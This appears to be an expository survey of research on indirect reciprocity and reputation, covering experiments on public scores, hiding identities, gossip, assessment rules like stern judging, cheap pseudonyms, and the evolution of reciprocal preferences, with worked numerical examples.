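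In their other experiment, participants played 50 rounds of a helping game with changing partners. The share of rounds that counted towards a public score was zero in one condition, 40 percent in the second and 80 percent in the third. Before deciding, a donor saw the recipient's score, the history between the two, and whether the current decision would count.

Both experiments supported the theory. When some decisions were public and others private, people were more generous in the public ones and less generous in the private ones than when all decisions were private. Generosity in both settings fell as the share of public decisions grew, and making more decisions public did not always raise overall generosity.

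These results are compatible with the large benefit of public scores in Zurich. A private score there hid a donor's behaviour from all future partners, so making it public gave donors a new reason to behave well. Participants in Hong and colleagues' experiments already had such a reason, because somebody who mattered to them saw even their private decisions. Visibility probably helps most when people would otherwise have no reputation to protect.

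### Choosing to be seen

Outside the laboratory, people can often choose whether to attach their names to what they do, and most donors seem to want to. In a pilot study for *More than just your name* (2024), 71 percent of donors on the fundraising site GoFundMe gave publicly. Engelmann and Fischbacher mention an experiment by Andreoni and Petrie in which people overwhelmingly chose to contribute to a project that announced contributions rather than to an anonymous one.

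A person who plans to defect has the opposite preference. Kamei let people act on it in *Endogenous Reputation Formation under the Shadow of the Future*. In groups of four, 236 participants played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, with a new random partner from the group each round and a 95 percent chance of another round. Against a cooperator, defecting earned 30 points and cooperating earned 25, so the temptation to defect was smaller than in Duffy and Ochs's game.

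Participants in some groups could not choose whether others saw their record. When they could identify their partners and recall how those partners had treated them, cooperation was 29 percentage points higher than when partners were anonymous. This increase comes from direct reciprocity, because participants didn't know how their partners had treated others. Cooperation was higher still when everyone in the group could see everyone's past choices. It started at about 65 percent and rose above 80 percent in the last three of the five games.

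In other groups, participants could hide their identity before each round, and anything they did while hidden stayed off their record. The results depended heavily on whether hiding was free.

| Who sees the choices of people who show their identity | Hiding when it is free | Hiding when it costs 2 points | Change in cooperation when people can hide for free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the partner | 39.5% | 3.3% | −31.9 points |
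| The whole group | 30.0% | 2.9% | −18.6 points |

When hiding cost 2 points, almost nobody hid, and cooperation did not differ significantly from that in the groups that had no choice. Defecting against a cooperator gained a player 5 points, so someone who hid and defected could still come out 3 points ahead in that round. Kamei suggests that people are especially tempted by an option that costs nothing, as they are by free goods in shops.

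Participants also learned that hiding could harm them. The share of hidden decisions fell to just over 10 percent in the last two games when the whole group could see the choices of those who showed their identity, but stayed above 30 percent when only the partner could see them. A good reputation was more useful when more people could see it, so people had more reason to show their identity.

People who showed their identity were also more likely to cooperate, and their partners responded to that choice. In the groups where everyone could see the choices, players who showed their identity cooperated 97.5 percent of the time with partners who also showed theirs, but only 68.5 percent of the time with partners who hid. Where only the partner could see, the rates were 64.5 and 36 percent.

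Zurich donors, by contrast, helped recipients with private scores almost as often as those with public ones. The computer had assigned the private scores, so donors could learn nothing about a person's character from the fact that their score was private. In Kamei's game, players chose whether to hide their identities, so partners had good reason to be suspicious of those who did.

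## When only part of the record can be seen

Most of the calculations so far assume that a partner either sees a record or doesn't. Outside the laboratory, people usually have partial or unreliable information, such as a couple of anecdotes about a stranger, a secondhand opinion that may be wrong, or the history of an account opened last week. Surprisingly, adding to this information makes cooperation impossible in some games.

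### Small samples and a few committed agents

Heller and Mohlin study a very large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Before each meeting, an agent sees k actions drawn at random from its partner's past actions toward others. It doesn't know when or in what order they happened, and it has no other information about its partner. Agents are patient, so they care about their average payoff over the long run.

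In Heller and Mohlin's model, nearly all agents use whichever rule earns them the most, while a tiny share are committed agents with fixed rules, such as tossing a coin at every meeting. Heller and Mohlin look for patterns of behaviour that survive as this share shrinks towards zero. In any large population, somebody will misjudge the others or have unusual preferences, so a pattern that depends on everyone calculating perfectly is unlikely to last.

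A small chance of meeting a committed agent made cooperation possible in the two-player game of Kreps and colleagues. But among strangers who can see only part of each other's records, the presence of a few committed agents undermines two earlier explanations of how cooperation could last.

Kandori described a contagion in which each agent cooperates until a partner defects against it, and then defects forever. The threat works only while agents believe that the contagion hasn't started. If just one agent always defects, the others will conclude that the contagion has probably started, even if they have met only cooperators for a long time. They then have little reason to keep cooperating.

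The other explanation relies on "belief-free" equilibria, in which agents respond to records so that everyone is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Indifferent agents are willing to reward good records and punish bad ones. But when committed agents are present, records predict behaviour, because someone who has often defected is more likely to defect again. If g and l differ, the gain from defecting depends on whether the partner cooperates or defects, so an agent can't be indifferent between the two actions with both a clean-record partner and a bad-record one.

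### When it pays more to defect against cooperators

If g is greater than l, an agent gains more by defecting against a cooperator than against a defector. Heller and Mohlin prove that the only equilibrium in such games is for everyone to defect, however many actions agents see.

Suppose Ada plans to defect in a tenth of her meetings. Her future partners will see the same mix of actions no matter whom she defects against, so she should defect against the partners from whom she gains the most. When g is greater than l, these are the partners most likely to cooperate, namely those with the cleanest records. If everyone reasons like Ada, agents with cleaner records face more defection. Partners then treat an agent that always defects at least as well as anyone else. That agent also gains from every defection, so it earns more than any agent that sometimes cooperates.

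The proof assumes that agents consider only the sample they have seen of their partner's actions. If agents can also use dates and their own history, Heller and Mohlin can rule out full cooperation but not partial cooperation.

### Forgiving a single defection

If g is less than l and agents see at least two actions, cooperation can last in essentially only one way. All normal agents cooperate when the sample shows no defections and defect when it shows two or more. When it shows one, some defect and others cooperate.

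The mixed response to a single defection is necessary. If everyone forgave it, Ada could defect once in every hundred meetings and almost never be punished, because only one in 10,000 samples of two would show two defections. If nobody forgave it, each defection would appear in two later samples on average and provoke two more defections, which would provoke four, and so on.

One of Heller and Mohlin's examples has g = 1, l = 3 and k = 2, and its committed agents toss coins. When a sample shows one defection, the chance that the partner is a committed agent is one third. The partner will therefore defect with probability 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6, since normal partners nearly always cooperate. By defecting, an agent gains on average

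1/6 × 3 + 5/6 × 1 = 4/3

On average, two later partners will see this defection in their samples. If a share p of agents punish a single defection, each of the two will defect with probability p, and each time one does, the agent gets −3 instead of 1. The expected loss is 2 × p × 4 = 8p, which equals the gain when p = 1/6. So one agent in six punishes a single defection and the other five forgive it. Punishers earn more than forgivers when fewer than a sixth of agents punish, and less when more than a sixth do. If more successful rules spread, the share should return to one sixth.

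A sample of one action is less useful than a larger one, because some partners forgive the single defection that a permanent defector's sample shows. The defector therefore sometimes gains 1 + g, and Heller and Mohlin show that cooperation can then last only if g is below 1 as well as below l. With two or more actions, a permanent defector's sample contains only defections, and every normal agent defects against it.

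Universal defection is also an equilibrium in all of these games, so the results describe when cooperation can last but don't imply that it will start.

### Seeing what the other side did

If Carla sees that Ben defected, she may want to know what his partner did. Heller and Mohlin consider three forms of observation that include some of this information.

An agent may see only whether a past meeting ended in conflict, meaning that at least one side defected. This resembles a dispute on a trading site in which buyer and seller blame each other. Agents may instead see both sides' actions, or see another agent's action only when that agent's partner cooperated.

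Punishing conflicts is risky because a conflict damages the victim's record too. Suppose Ben defects against Ada, who cooperated. He gains g, then loses l + 1 each time a later partner punishes him by defecting, so deterring him takes at least g/(l + 1) such defections on average. But later partners can't tell which of them defected, so the conflict leads to as many defections against Ada, for a total of at least 2g/(l + 1). If this total is greater than 1, defection spreads through the population. Cooperation can therefore last only if g is less than (l + 1)/2. Heller and Mohlin call games below this threshold "mild" and games above it "acute".

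The same threshold applies when agents see both sides' actions, but for a different reason. Agents will punish defectors only if they can expect observers to treat mutual defection leniently. In an acute game, deterrence requires so much punishment that most lone defections come from normal agents who were punishing a partner. A lone defection is therefore fairly reassuring. Mutual defection is more worrying because it probably involved a committed agent, who may well defect again. Observers therefore respond more harshly to mutual defection, which removes the leniency that cooperation depends on.

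When agents see only what Ben did to cooperators, cooperation can last in every prisoner's dilemma. Defecting against a defector never appears on his record, so he can punish without losing anything later.

The four games below differ in whether g exceeds l and whether they are mild or acute. The last four columns show whether cooperation can last when agents see at least two past meetings.

| g and l | New defections per conflict, at least | Partner's actions only | Conflicts | Both sides' actions | Actions against cooperators |
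|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 1.0 | 0.90 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.80 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| 1.5 and 1.8 | 1.07 | yes | no | no | yes |
| 0.8 and 0.5 | 1.07 | no | no | no | yes |

An agent who sees both sides' actions knows everything that the other three kinds of observer know. In the game with g = 1.5 and l = 1.8, cooperation can last when agents see only their partners' own actions, but not when they also see what the other side did. Everyone would be better off ignoring the other side's actions, but no individual gains by ignoring information that helps predict a partner's next move. In the game with g = 0.6 and l = 0.5, also seeing the other side's actions makes cooperation possible.

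A trading site could use the safest form of observation by publishing only how a trader treated partners who kept their side of the deal. This has much the same effect as the rules of standing, under which observers excuse a refusal to help someone bad. Here, observers never see the refusal, so they don't have to be willing to excuse it.

### The donation game lies on the boundary

In the donation game, g and l are equal, and both are 2/3 in the running example. When both agents choose simultaneously and see only each other's past actions, cooperation can still last through partial forgiveness, where only a share p of agents punish a single refusal. Refusing saves an agent 6 points, but each refusal appears in k later samples on average, and each punishment loses the agent 15 points. The expected loss equals the saving when k × p × 15 = 6. With k = 2, one agent in five punishes a single refusal.

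This cooperation is fragile. A donor gives up 6 points whoever the recipient is, so many other patterns of response are also equilibria, including belief-free ones. Heller and Mohlin note that none of these patterns is evolutionarily stable, so none can reliably resist a small group that starts behaving differently, whereas universal defection can.

A donation game is mild when the ratio of the cost of helping to its benefit, c/b, is below 0.5. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 15, the game is mild, and each conflict needs to provoke only 0.8 new defections. Heller and Mohlin's results for mild games imply that cooperation can then be evolutionarily stable if agents see conflicts or both sides' actions. So a refusal should be easier to deter if observers also learn how the other person behaved, as long as c/b is low.

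Duffy and Ochs's game has c/b = 0.5, exactly on both boundaries. Their students also saw at most one of their partner's past actions, so the low rate of cooperation is unsurprising given the theory.

### How one misperceived act spreads disagreement

Heller and Mohlin's basic model assumes that the samples are accurate. In *Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information*, Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues (2018) drop this assumption in studying rules for judging agents good or bad. Each agent keeps its own list of who is good. Each onlooker sees a donor's action with some probability and occasionally mistakes help for refusal, or refusal for help.

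Suppose everyone uses stern judging, which approves of helping good people and refusing bad ones, and condemns the opposite. Ben helps a good person, but Ada thinks she saw him refuse, so she alone considers him bad. Carla then helps Ben. Everyone else approves, but Ada thinks Carla has helped a bad person, so she considers Carla bad too. When Ada next meets Ben, she refuses to help him, and everyone else concludes that Ada is bad. Ada's one mistake has led to disagreements about three people, although everyone applies the same rule.

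More forgiving rules limit some of this damage. Under simple standing, helping is always good, so Ada would not have condemned Carla. Hilbe and colleagues calculated how populations recover from a single disagreement under each of the leading eight rules. Recovery was least likely and slowest under two of them, one of which was stern judging. In a simulation with repeated errors, agents who used stern judging ended up with random opinions of everyone, while agents who used the other rule eventually considered everyone bad.

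Hilbe and colleagues also tested whether each rule could compete with unconditional helpers and defectors when agents tend to imitate those who earn more. With 50 agents and a b/c of 5, onlookers saw 90 percent of acts and misperceived 5 percent of what they saw. Four of the eight rules, including stern judging and simple standing, were used less than 1 percent of the time. Under these four rules, it is good for one bad agent to refuse to help another, so defectors can earn good reputations by refusing each other. In a population with equal numbers of defectors, unconditional helpers and agents using one of these rules, the agents using the rule considered between 31 and 50 percent of defectors good.

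The most successful rule, consistent standing, was in use 89 percent of the time. It resembles stern judging but expects two bad people to help each other, which gives them a way to regain a good reputation. Even so, cooperation rarely exceeded 65 percent across the benefit-to-cost ratios, error rates and shares of observed acts that Hilbe and colleagues tested. When onlookers saw every act, cooperation among agents who all used consistent standing fell below 70 percent once the error rate exceeded 5 percent.

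### Why agents need to agree

In *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*, Murase and Hilbe (2024) identify a common cause of these failures. They prove that no cooperative rule is evolutionarily stable if agents' opinions of any third person are statistically independent.

Suppose Ada, a self-interested donor, is deciding whether to help Ben while Carla watches. The effect on Ada's reputation depends on Carla's opinion of Ben. If opinions are independent, Ada can't infer Carla's opinion from her own, so she has no reason to act on her own. She should help everyone if helping improves her reputation enough on average, and nobody if it doesn't. Either way, she doesn't discriminate between recipients, and a good reputation is valuable because donors discriminate in favor of those who have one.

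The one exception is when agents help bad recipients just often enough to make a good reputation worth exactly what it costs to earn. If helping costs 6 and gives the recipient 15, image scorers would do this by always helping good recipients and helping bad ones 60 percent of the time. Every way of behaving would then earn the same, so nobody would gain by deviating, but nothing would stop the population from drifting towards other behaviour.

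For opinions that agree to some extent, we can work out how much agreement a rule needs. Under stern judging, helping Ben improves Ada's reputation with Carla if Carla thinks he is good and damages it if she thinks he is bad. Let y be the chance that Carla considers Ben good when Ada does. Ignoring errors, helping him raises Ada's chance of a good reputation by y − (1 − y), so it pays when

(2y − 1) × 15 > 6

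This requires y to be above 0.7. Murase and Hilbe find that y is only about 0.5 when all agents can watch every act but don't communicate, so Ada gains nothing by helping.

Simple standing does much better on this measure, with y at about 0.98 when onlookers misjudge 2 percent of acts. But it can give donors a reason to help even recipients they consider bad. When errors are rare and defectors absent, few people have bad reputations, and Carla disagrees with Ada about roughly half of those Ada considers bad. If Ada refuses one of them, she saves 6 points but loses 0.5 × 15 = 7.5 on average, so she does better by helping. Under these conditions, simple standing is stable only if b/c is between about 1 and 2. A larger benefit makes it unstable because the risk of refusing someone whom others consider good then outweighs the saving.

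Murase and Hilbe's proof doesn't rule out a lasting mixture of strategies. Earlier models suggest that agents who use simple standing can coexist with unconditional helpers and keep defectors out, but it is unknown whether such a mixture could withstand a wider range of strategies. Even when agents agree, others who judge acts differently might be able to invade.

### How much gossip is enough

Theorists have often assumed that gossip makes people's opinions agree before they act on them. Kawakatsu, Kessinger and Plotkin (2023), in *A mechanistic model of gossip, reputations, and cooperation*, calculated how much gossip this takes. In their model, agents first form private opinions by watching how each donor treated one randomly chosen recipient. They then gossip for T rounds. In each round, for each member of the population, every agent asks one random person for their opinion of that member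 and adopts it.

In a population of N agents, this multiplies the rate of disagreement by e^(−τ), where τ = T/N. Kawakatsu and colleagues also consider a version in which each agent consults a single shared source with probability Q and otherwise keeps its own opinion. Two agents' opinions must match if both consulted the source, which happens with probability Q². The two versions have the same effect when

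τ = −log(1 − Q²)

Without gossip, stern judging always ends in universal defection in this model, however large the benefit of helping. With enough gossip, a population of discriminators can resist defectors and unconditional helpers. The table uses Kawakatsu and colleagues' formula for the minimum amount of gossip needed, assuming that donors fail to carry out 2 percent of intended help and onlookers misjudge 2 percent of acts.

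| b/c | Minimum τ | Rounds of gossip among 100 agents | Equivalent chance of consulting a shared source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.51 | 51 | 63% |
| 2.5 (running example) | 0.26 | 26 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.12 | 12 | 33% |
| 10 | 0.06 | 6 | 24% |

In the running example, each of the 100 agents has to ask at least 26 others about Ben and everyone else between one set of observations and the next. At this minimum, a discriminator considers only about 63 percent of other discriminators good, so discriminators still refuse each other more than a third of the time. Raising τ to 1 increases the share considered good to about 90 percent. Universal defection is also still stable, so gossip can protect existing cooperation but can't start it among defectors.

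Since τ is T/N, the number of rounds grows in proportion to the population. A town of 1,000 would need about 260 rounds, while the required chance of consulting a shared source would stay at 48 percent. This is another reason to expect indirect reciprocity to matter less in large groups, at least where people rely on word of mouth. These figures are probably too high, because agents in the model adopt the last opinion they hear, and people who compared several opinions would presumably agree sooner.

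An institution that monitors behaviour and publishes its verdicts can also act as a shared source, and if everyone consults it, opinions agree completely. The basic theory of the leading eight effectively assumes this, with one observer judging each act and telling everyone. *Making public reputation out of private assessments* (2024) says this may have been close to the truth when news was rare and small parties of travellers carried it. Its own model instead combines many private assessments into one public reputation, using a continuous scale rather than just good and bad.

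Empathy can also replace gossip. An empathetic observer judges Ada's refusal to help Ben by Ada's opinion of him instead of the observer's own. Ada then gets credit for acting properly on her belief, even if it was mistaken. Kawakatsu and colleagues show that judging empathetically with probability Q² is mathematically equivalent to consulting a shared source with probability Q. In the running example, observers would need to take the donor's point of view about 23 percent of the time.

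Gossip can also be biased, with people passing on opinions that are too positive or too negative. In Kawakatsu and colleagues' model, this bias can help or harm cooperation, depending on its direction and size. Murase and Hilbe derive the same minimum amount of unbiased gossip from their own theory. They also show that with this much gossip, discriminators can resist any other way of acting on the same judgements, as well as the two unconditional strategies.

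Other researchers have tried to make judgements less sensitive to errors. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information*, Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues (2023) replaced good and bad with graded scores, so that one misperceived act need not ruin a good reputation. Lab Manager reports that Plotkin's group later found that observers can sustain cooperation by considering several of a person's actions and forgiving some bad ones, which the group calls "look twice, forgive once". This resembles the partial forgiveness in Heller and Mohlin's equilibrium, but there forgiveness serves to stop punishment from spreading, and agents see each action correctly. More recently, *Gossip Agents* (2026) extends the study of gossip to opinions that spread over changing networks of learning agents.

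### Starting again under a new name

Gossip, institutions and forgiving rules all depend on a record staying attached to its owner. On many websites, people can abandon a bad record by opening a new account. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, analyse what happens when new names are free. Their agents meet at random in a large population, live for a limited time, can change their identities, and occasionally make mistakes.

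When people can change their names freely, a community can't keep treating defectors worse than newcomers, because they will return under new names. If it treats newcomers as well as established members, defectors lose nothing. Friedman and Resnick find that a good deal of cooperation can still emerge if newcomers "pay their dues", which means accepting poor treatment from established members for a while.

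We can estimate the dues in the running example. Suppose both sides choose simultaneously, established members always help each other, and each member has a chance w of another meeting. A member who defects saves 6 points and can return under a new name. If established members refuse a newcomer with probability d at its first meeting, while still expecting its help, the returning defector loses 15d points on average. Defecting therefore doesn't pay when

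w × d × 15 > 6, or d > 0.4/w

Refusing newcomers wastes a smaller share of the possible gains when members stay longer. If members have ten meetings on average (w = 0.9), the community must refuse newcomers at least 44 percent of the time. Each refusal wastes 9 points, because the newcomer loses 15 and the established member saves 6. The average loss is about 4 points per newcomer, out of the 90 points that ten meetings of mutual help would bring. If members have only two meetings on average, the community must refuse 80 percent of newcomers and wastes 40 percent of the possible gains.

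Honest newcomers bear much of this loss. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium in their game can sustain significantly more cooperation than paying dues, so a different arrangement would not avoid much of the loss.

The possibility of mistakes matters to this result. If nobody ever defected by accident, a community could trust every newcomer and threaten to stop trusting all newcomers after a single defection. The threat would deter everyone, so the community would never have to carry it out. But if people occasionally defect by mistake, one of those defections will eventually trigger the punishment.

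If people can erase their own records, those with the worst records have the most reason to do so. A blank record then becomes a bad sign, as a hidden identity was in Kamei's experiment.

Banning anonymity would remove the need for dues, but also the privacy that many people want. Friedman and Resnick consider charging for names instead. In the running example with w = 0.9, a fee of about 6.7 points would deter defection as effectively as dues, and the community could trust newcomers at once. The fee moves points from one person to another, whereas a refusal destroys them. However, the fee may keep out people who would gain little from joining. Smaller fees may be enough in practice, as Kamei's 2-point fee for hiding was.

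Friedman and Resnick also propose giving people free names that they can't replace. An issuer would give each person only one name in each community, using encryption so that nobody could connect the name to the person. Members could then trust newcomers, because a newcomer could not be a past defector under a new name.

A register of names doesn't work unless something restricts people from taking new ones. *Cheap Pseudonyms, Privacy, and Sex Offenders* (2007) applies this idea to proposals in Britain and the United States to list the names that sex offenders use online. An offender could avoid the list by choosing another name.

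## Which kind of agent gains ground over time

In Zurich, the students who helped mainly when others could see their scores earned the most. If people copy whoever does well, such differences in earnings change the mix of agents, so r rises or falls.

Replicator dynamics is the standard model of this process. A type's share of the population grows when the type earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. With only two types, reciprocators (share r) and unconditional defectors, the rule is

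dr/dt = r(1 − r)(π_R − π_D)

where π_R and π_D are the average payoffs of the two types. Change is slow when either type is rare.

For the payoffs, we can use Nowak's case, in which both partners choose whether to help and reciprocators help everyone except partners they know to be defectors. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 15, this gives

π_R = 9r − 6(1 − q)(1 − r)

π_D = 15(1 − q)r

π_R − π_D = 9qr − 6(1 − q)

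When records are hidden (q = 0), reciprocators earn 6 points less than defectors at every value of r. When records are fully visible (q = 1), they earn 9r points more. When records are partly visible, reciprocators gain ground only if r is above 2(1 − q)/(3q).

Suppose every agent also earns 30 points from other activities and reproduces in proportion to its total points. With hidden records and r = 0.5, reciprocators have 31.5 points each and defectors 37.5, so reciprocators make up 0.5 × 31.5/34.5, or 46 percent, of the next generation.

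| Chance that a record is seen | Share reciprocators need in order to grow | Share at start | After 5 generations | After 10 generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (hidden) | they always shrink | 50% | 29% | 13% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 50% | 47% | 43% |
| 0.8 | 17% | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 1 (visible) | any | 50% | 69% | 86% |

The 30 points affect only how fast one kind of agent gains ground. Under Nowak's condition, an established population of helpers can resist a few defectors when q > 0.4. The second column shows how many reciprocators a population needs at the start to become established. At q = 0.8, for example, a population that starts with 10 percent reciprocators will lose them.

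The hidden case assumes that reciprocators keep helping strangers no matter how often strangers let them down. The donor in the example of Levine's model would stop helping once r fell below 40 percent. After that, nobody would help, everyone would earn nothing from the game, and selection would no longer favor either type. Reciprocators would survive, but an observer couldn't tell them from defectors.

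Even when records are visible, defectors can return after dying out. In their absence, unconditional helpers earn the same 9 points as reciprocators, so chance decides which of the two becomes more common. If unconditional helpers ever exceed 60 percent of the population, a new defector earns more than 15 × 0.6 = 9 points, and defectors spread again.

### The case against looking at the recipient

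The table also assumes that anyone who sees a record can tell a defector from a reciprocator who refused a defector. Under image scoring they can't, because any refusal lowers the score by one, whoever is refused. Leimar and Hammerstein (2001), in *Evolution of cooperation through indirect reciprocity*, argue that discriminating is then against an agent's own interest.

1. Other agents decide whether to help Ben by looking at Ben's score.
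2. His score rises when he helps and falls when he refuses, whoever the recipient is.
3. Helping costs him 6 points, whoever the recipient is.
4. The recipient's score therefore makes no difference to what Ben pays or what he gets back, and his most profitable rule depends only on his own score.
5. Agents that follow such a rule earn more than agents that discriminate, so they replace them.

Suppose everyone else helps anyone with a score of at least 0, and a fifth of recipients have negative scores. Ben starts at 0 and alternates between helping and refusing. His score is always 0 or 1, so he always qualifies for help, and he gives up an average of 3 points per turn as donor. A discriminator helps four recipients in five, so it gives up 4.8 points per turn and builds up a higher score than it needs. If it refuses a recipient with a negative score while its own score is 0, it also stops qualifying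 for help.

As agents like Ben spread, fewer donors look at the recipient's score. Cooperation eventually collapses, as it did when Nowak and Sigmund simulated agents that considered only their own scores.

Leimar and Hammerstein suspected that discriminators won in Nowak and Sigmund's main simulation because of its setting. It used a single isolated group of 100 agents, where a type that earns slightly less than others can still take over by luck, and helpers gave up only a tenth of what recipients gained. Leimar and Hammerstein instead simulated many groups linked by migration, and found that selection eliminated image scoring unless luck played a very large part or helpers gave up very little. Agents who aimed for good standing usually beat image scorers.

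### Replies to the argument

The argument doesn't apply to standing, because the effect of a refusal on Ben's reputation depends on the recipient. If he refuses every second time, most of his refusals are to people in good standing, and each of those can lose him 15 points. If he helps everyone to avoid that risk, he gives up 6 points per turn, while a discriminator gives up only 4.8. *A tale of two defectors* (Panchanathan and Boyd, 2003) found that cooperation based on standing remains evolutionarily stable when agents make errors, unlike cooperation based on image scoring.

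Some communities have had rules that excused cheating a known cheat. In the eleventh century, a coalition of Mediterranean merchants agreed never to employ an agent who had cheated one of them. If a known cheat later traded on his own account, agents who cheated him did not count as cheats. *The Evolution of Morals under Indirect Reciprocity* (Gaudeul, Keser and Müller, 2019) takes this example from the historian Avner Greif.

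The drawback of standing is that tracking it uses resources. A discriminator saves 6 points each time it refuses someone in bad standing, so looking up recipients saves at most 1.2 points per decision if a fifth of them are in bad standing, and 0.12 if only 2 percent are. Discriminators who have made defectors rare may therefore lose ground to unconditional helpers, who don't check.

Another reply is that agents can use both scores. Ben loses nothing by saving his refusals for people with bad scores, and about half of the strongly strategic students in Zurich favoured recipients with good scores. As long as enough donors do this, a good score keeps some of its value even under image scoring. But Ben doesn't gain from it either, so selection wouldn't restore the habit if it faded.

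### Several rules side by side

Most of this theory assumes that a whole population judges people by the same rule, but Gaudeul, Keser and Müller do not. In their model, a donor sees whether the recipient helped last time and whether the recipient's partner in that encounter had helped the time before. That makes four possible histories and 2⁴ = 16 rules for whom to help, which compete under replicator dynamics. Agents sometimes fail to help when they mean to and sometimes misread a history.

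Universal refusal is always stable. Two cooperative outcomes can be stable as well, and both are mixtures:

- When c/b is below about 0.2, unconditional helpers coexist with agents who refuse only people who refused a helper.
- When c/b is between about 0.2 and 0.5, these two rules coexist with two more. Agents using one of them refuse anyone who refused last time, and agents using the other refuse only people who refused a refuser.

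These limits apply when errors are rare. Unconditional helpers can't last alone because defectors would exploit them. Most of the people a defector refuses to help have been helpful, so refusing to help anyone who refused a helper is an accurate way to punish defectors. As helping requires a greater sacrifice, defecting becomes more tempting, and the population needs to punish other refusals too.

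Gaudeul and colleagues tested the model with 168 people in groups of 12, who never met the same partner twice. Helping gave the partner 25 points. It cost the helper 5 points in half of the groups and 10 in the other half. The 10-point groups have the same c/b as the running example. In the last period, participants said what they would do for each possible history.

| What the partner did last time | Would help, c/b = 0.2 | Would help, c/b = 0.4 |
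|---|---|---|
| Helped a helper | 92% | 77% |
| Helped a refuser | 82% | 77% |
| Refused a helper | 43% | 44% |
| Refused a refuser | 42% | 38% |

Of the 168 participants, 129 used one of the four predicted rules, compared with the quarter expected if they had chosen at random. These four are all the rules under which a participant always helps someone who helped last time, so the result is good evidence that people reward help but much weaker evidence for the rest of the theory.

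The model's more specific predictions fit the data less well. Participants' choices changed unexpectedly about 7.5 percent of the time, which Gaudeul and colleagues use as an estimate of the error rate. With that error rate and a c/b of 0.2, their formulas predict that 85 to 91 percent of agents will refuse only those who refused a helper. In the experiment, 11 of 84 participants did. Across both conditions, 16 participants used this rule and 19 used the opposite one, refusing only those who had refused a refuser. The two groups' choices roughly cancelled out, which is why the last two rows of the table are so similar.

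The fit is better at c/b = 0.4, where the formulas imply that about half of agents should help each kind of refuser. But at an error rate of 7.5 percent, cooperation is stable only up to c/b = 0.403, so in theory it was barely stable in this condition. In the experiment, helping raised a person's chance of getting help next time by 33 or 39 percentage points, depending on whom they helped, but it had to raise that chance by 40 points to be worthwhile. Someone who always refused would have done about as well as anyone else. Twelve of the 84 people always refused, and most had settled on this early. In the condition with the lower c/b, helping was clearly worthwhile, and only six always refused.

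### Selecting preferences instead of rules

In all these models, selection acts on rules of behaviour. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari proposed an approach in which agents choose whatever they like best and selection acts on their preferences. An agent may enjoy returning a favour, but only the points it earns determine how common its preference becomes. Güth and Yaari showed that a preference for reciprocity can survive because partners who know about it behave differently, even though acting on any preference other than for points seems bound to lose points.

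If Carla helps Ben in a single meeting of his game, a reciprocal Ben returns the help and ends with 9 points, while a self-interested Ben keeps all 15. Suppose Carla can tell which type he is with probability p. Otherwise she knows only r, and helps if r is above 0.4.

| Share of reciprocal agents | Reciprocal Ben earns | Self-interested Ben earns |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 9p | 0 |
| Above 40% | 9 | 15(1 − p) |

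If p is above 0.4, reciprocal agents earn more in both rows and take over. If p is between 0 and 0.4, they gain ground when r is below 40 percent and lose it when r is above, so r settles at 40 percent. If p is zero, r falls to 40 percent and Carla stops helping anyone. So even a preference that shows only occasionally keeps a large minority of reciprocal agents in the population.

*If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) explains how others might detect a person's preferences. Blushing when you lie is embarrassing, but people who know that you blush can trust you when you don't. A conscience similarly commits its owner to keeping promises even when keeping them becomes unattractive, and others will rely on those promises if they can detect the conscience.

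Detecting self-interested agents usually takes effort, which limits how far reciprocal agents can spread. Suppose Carla can learn Ben's type for certain by giving up 1.2 points. The check saves her 6 points if Ben is self-interested, so it is worthwhile while more than 20 percent of people are self-interested. Below that share she trusts everyone, self-interested agents earn more than reciprocal ones, and their share rises back to 20 percent. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* reports that Frank later argued that evolution should favour more scrutiny when cheats do more damage. If a self-interested partner made Carla lose 12 points instead of 6, she would keep checking until only 10 percent of people were self-interested.

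Cheats also gain by learning to look honest, so Frank's argument depends on the signal of honesty staying hard to fake. Nobody can guarantee this, and it is the weakest part of his argument.

In *Evolution of Preferences* (2007), Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya let selection act on every possible preference in any two-player game. If players can see each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that no other way of playing would give players more points on average. If they can't, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium in points, where neither player could earn more by changing only their own behaviour. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. They also found that even a tiny chance of seeing preferences can make an inefficient outcome unstable, much as any p above zero gives reciprocal agents a foothold in Ben's game.

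These results make it important to explain why preferences would be visible at all, and many of the models simply assume it.

### Seeing a record and seeing a preference

Seeing an agent's record is a poor substitute for seeing its preferences, because a self-interested agent can build the same record as a reciprocal one. In the five-meeting version of Ben's game with r = 0.5, the two kinds of Ben earn the following totals, which show how much this matters to selection.

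| What partners can see | Reciprocal Ben | Self-interested Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 45 | 75 |
| His record | 45 | 51 |
| His preference | 45 | 0 |

Publishing Ben's record reduces the self-interested Ben's lead over the reciprocal Ben from 30 points to the 6 points he keeps in the last meeting. The reciprocal Ben comes out ahead only when others can see which preference Ben has. So visible records can make nearly everyone behave well while selection still slowly favours agents who do so for selfish reasons.

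If that went on long enough, there would be too few reciprocal agents left to imitate. Kreps and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that a player might be committed to tit-for-tat, without asking why such players exist. *Rational actors, tit-for-tat types, and the evolution of cooperation* (Guttman, 1996) puts rational players and tit-for-tat players into one evolutionary model, so evolution produces the uncertainty about types.

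Guttman later replaced the tit-for-tat players with "reciprocators", who calculate as carefully as "opportunists" but prefer cooperating with a partner to exploiting one. *On the evolutionary stability of preferences for reciprocity* (Guttman, 2000) showed that this preference can survive under a variety of conditions. The model in *Repeated interaction and the evolution of preferences for reciprocity* (Guttman, 2003) has only one evolutionary equilibrium, which contains both types. In that equilibrium, reciprocators cooperate throughout their careers, and opportunists cooperate until the last stage.

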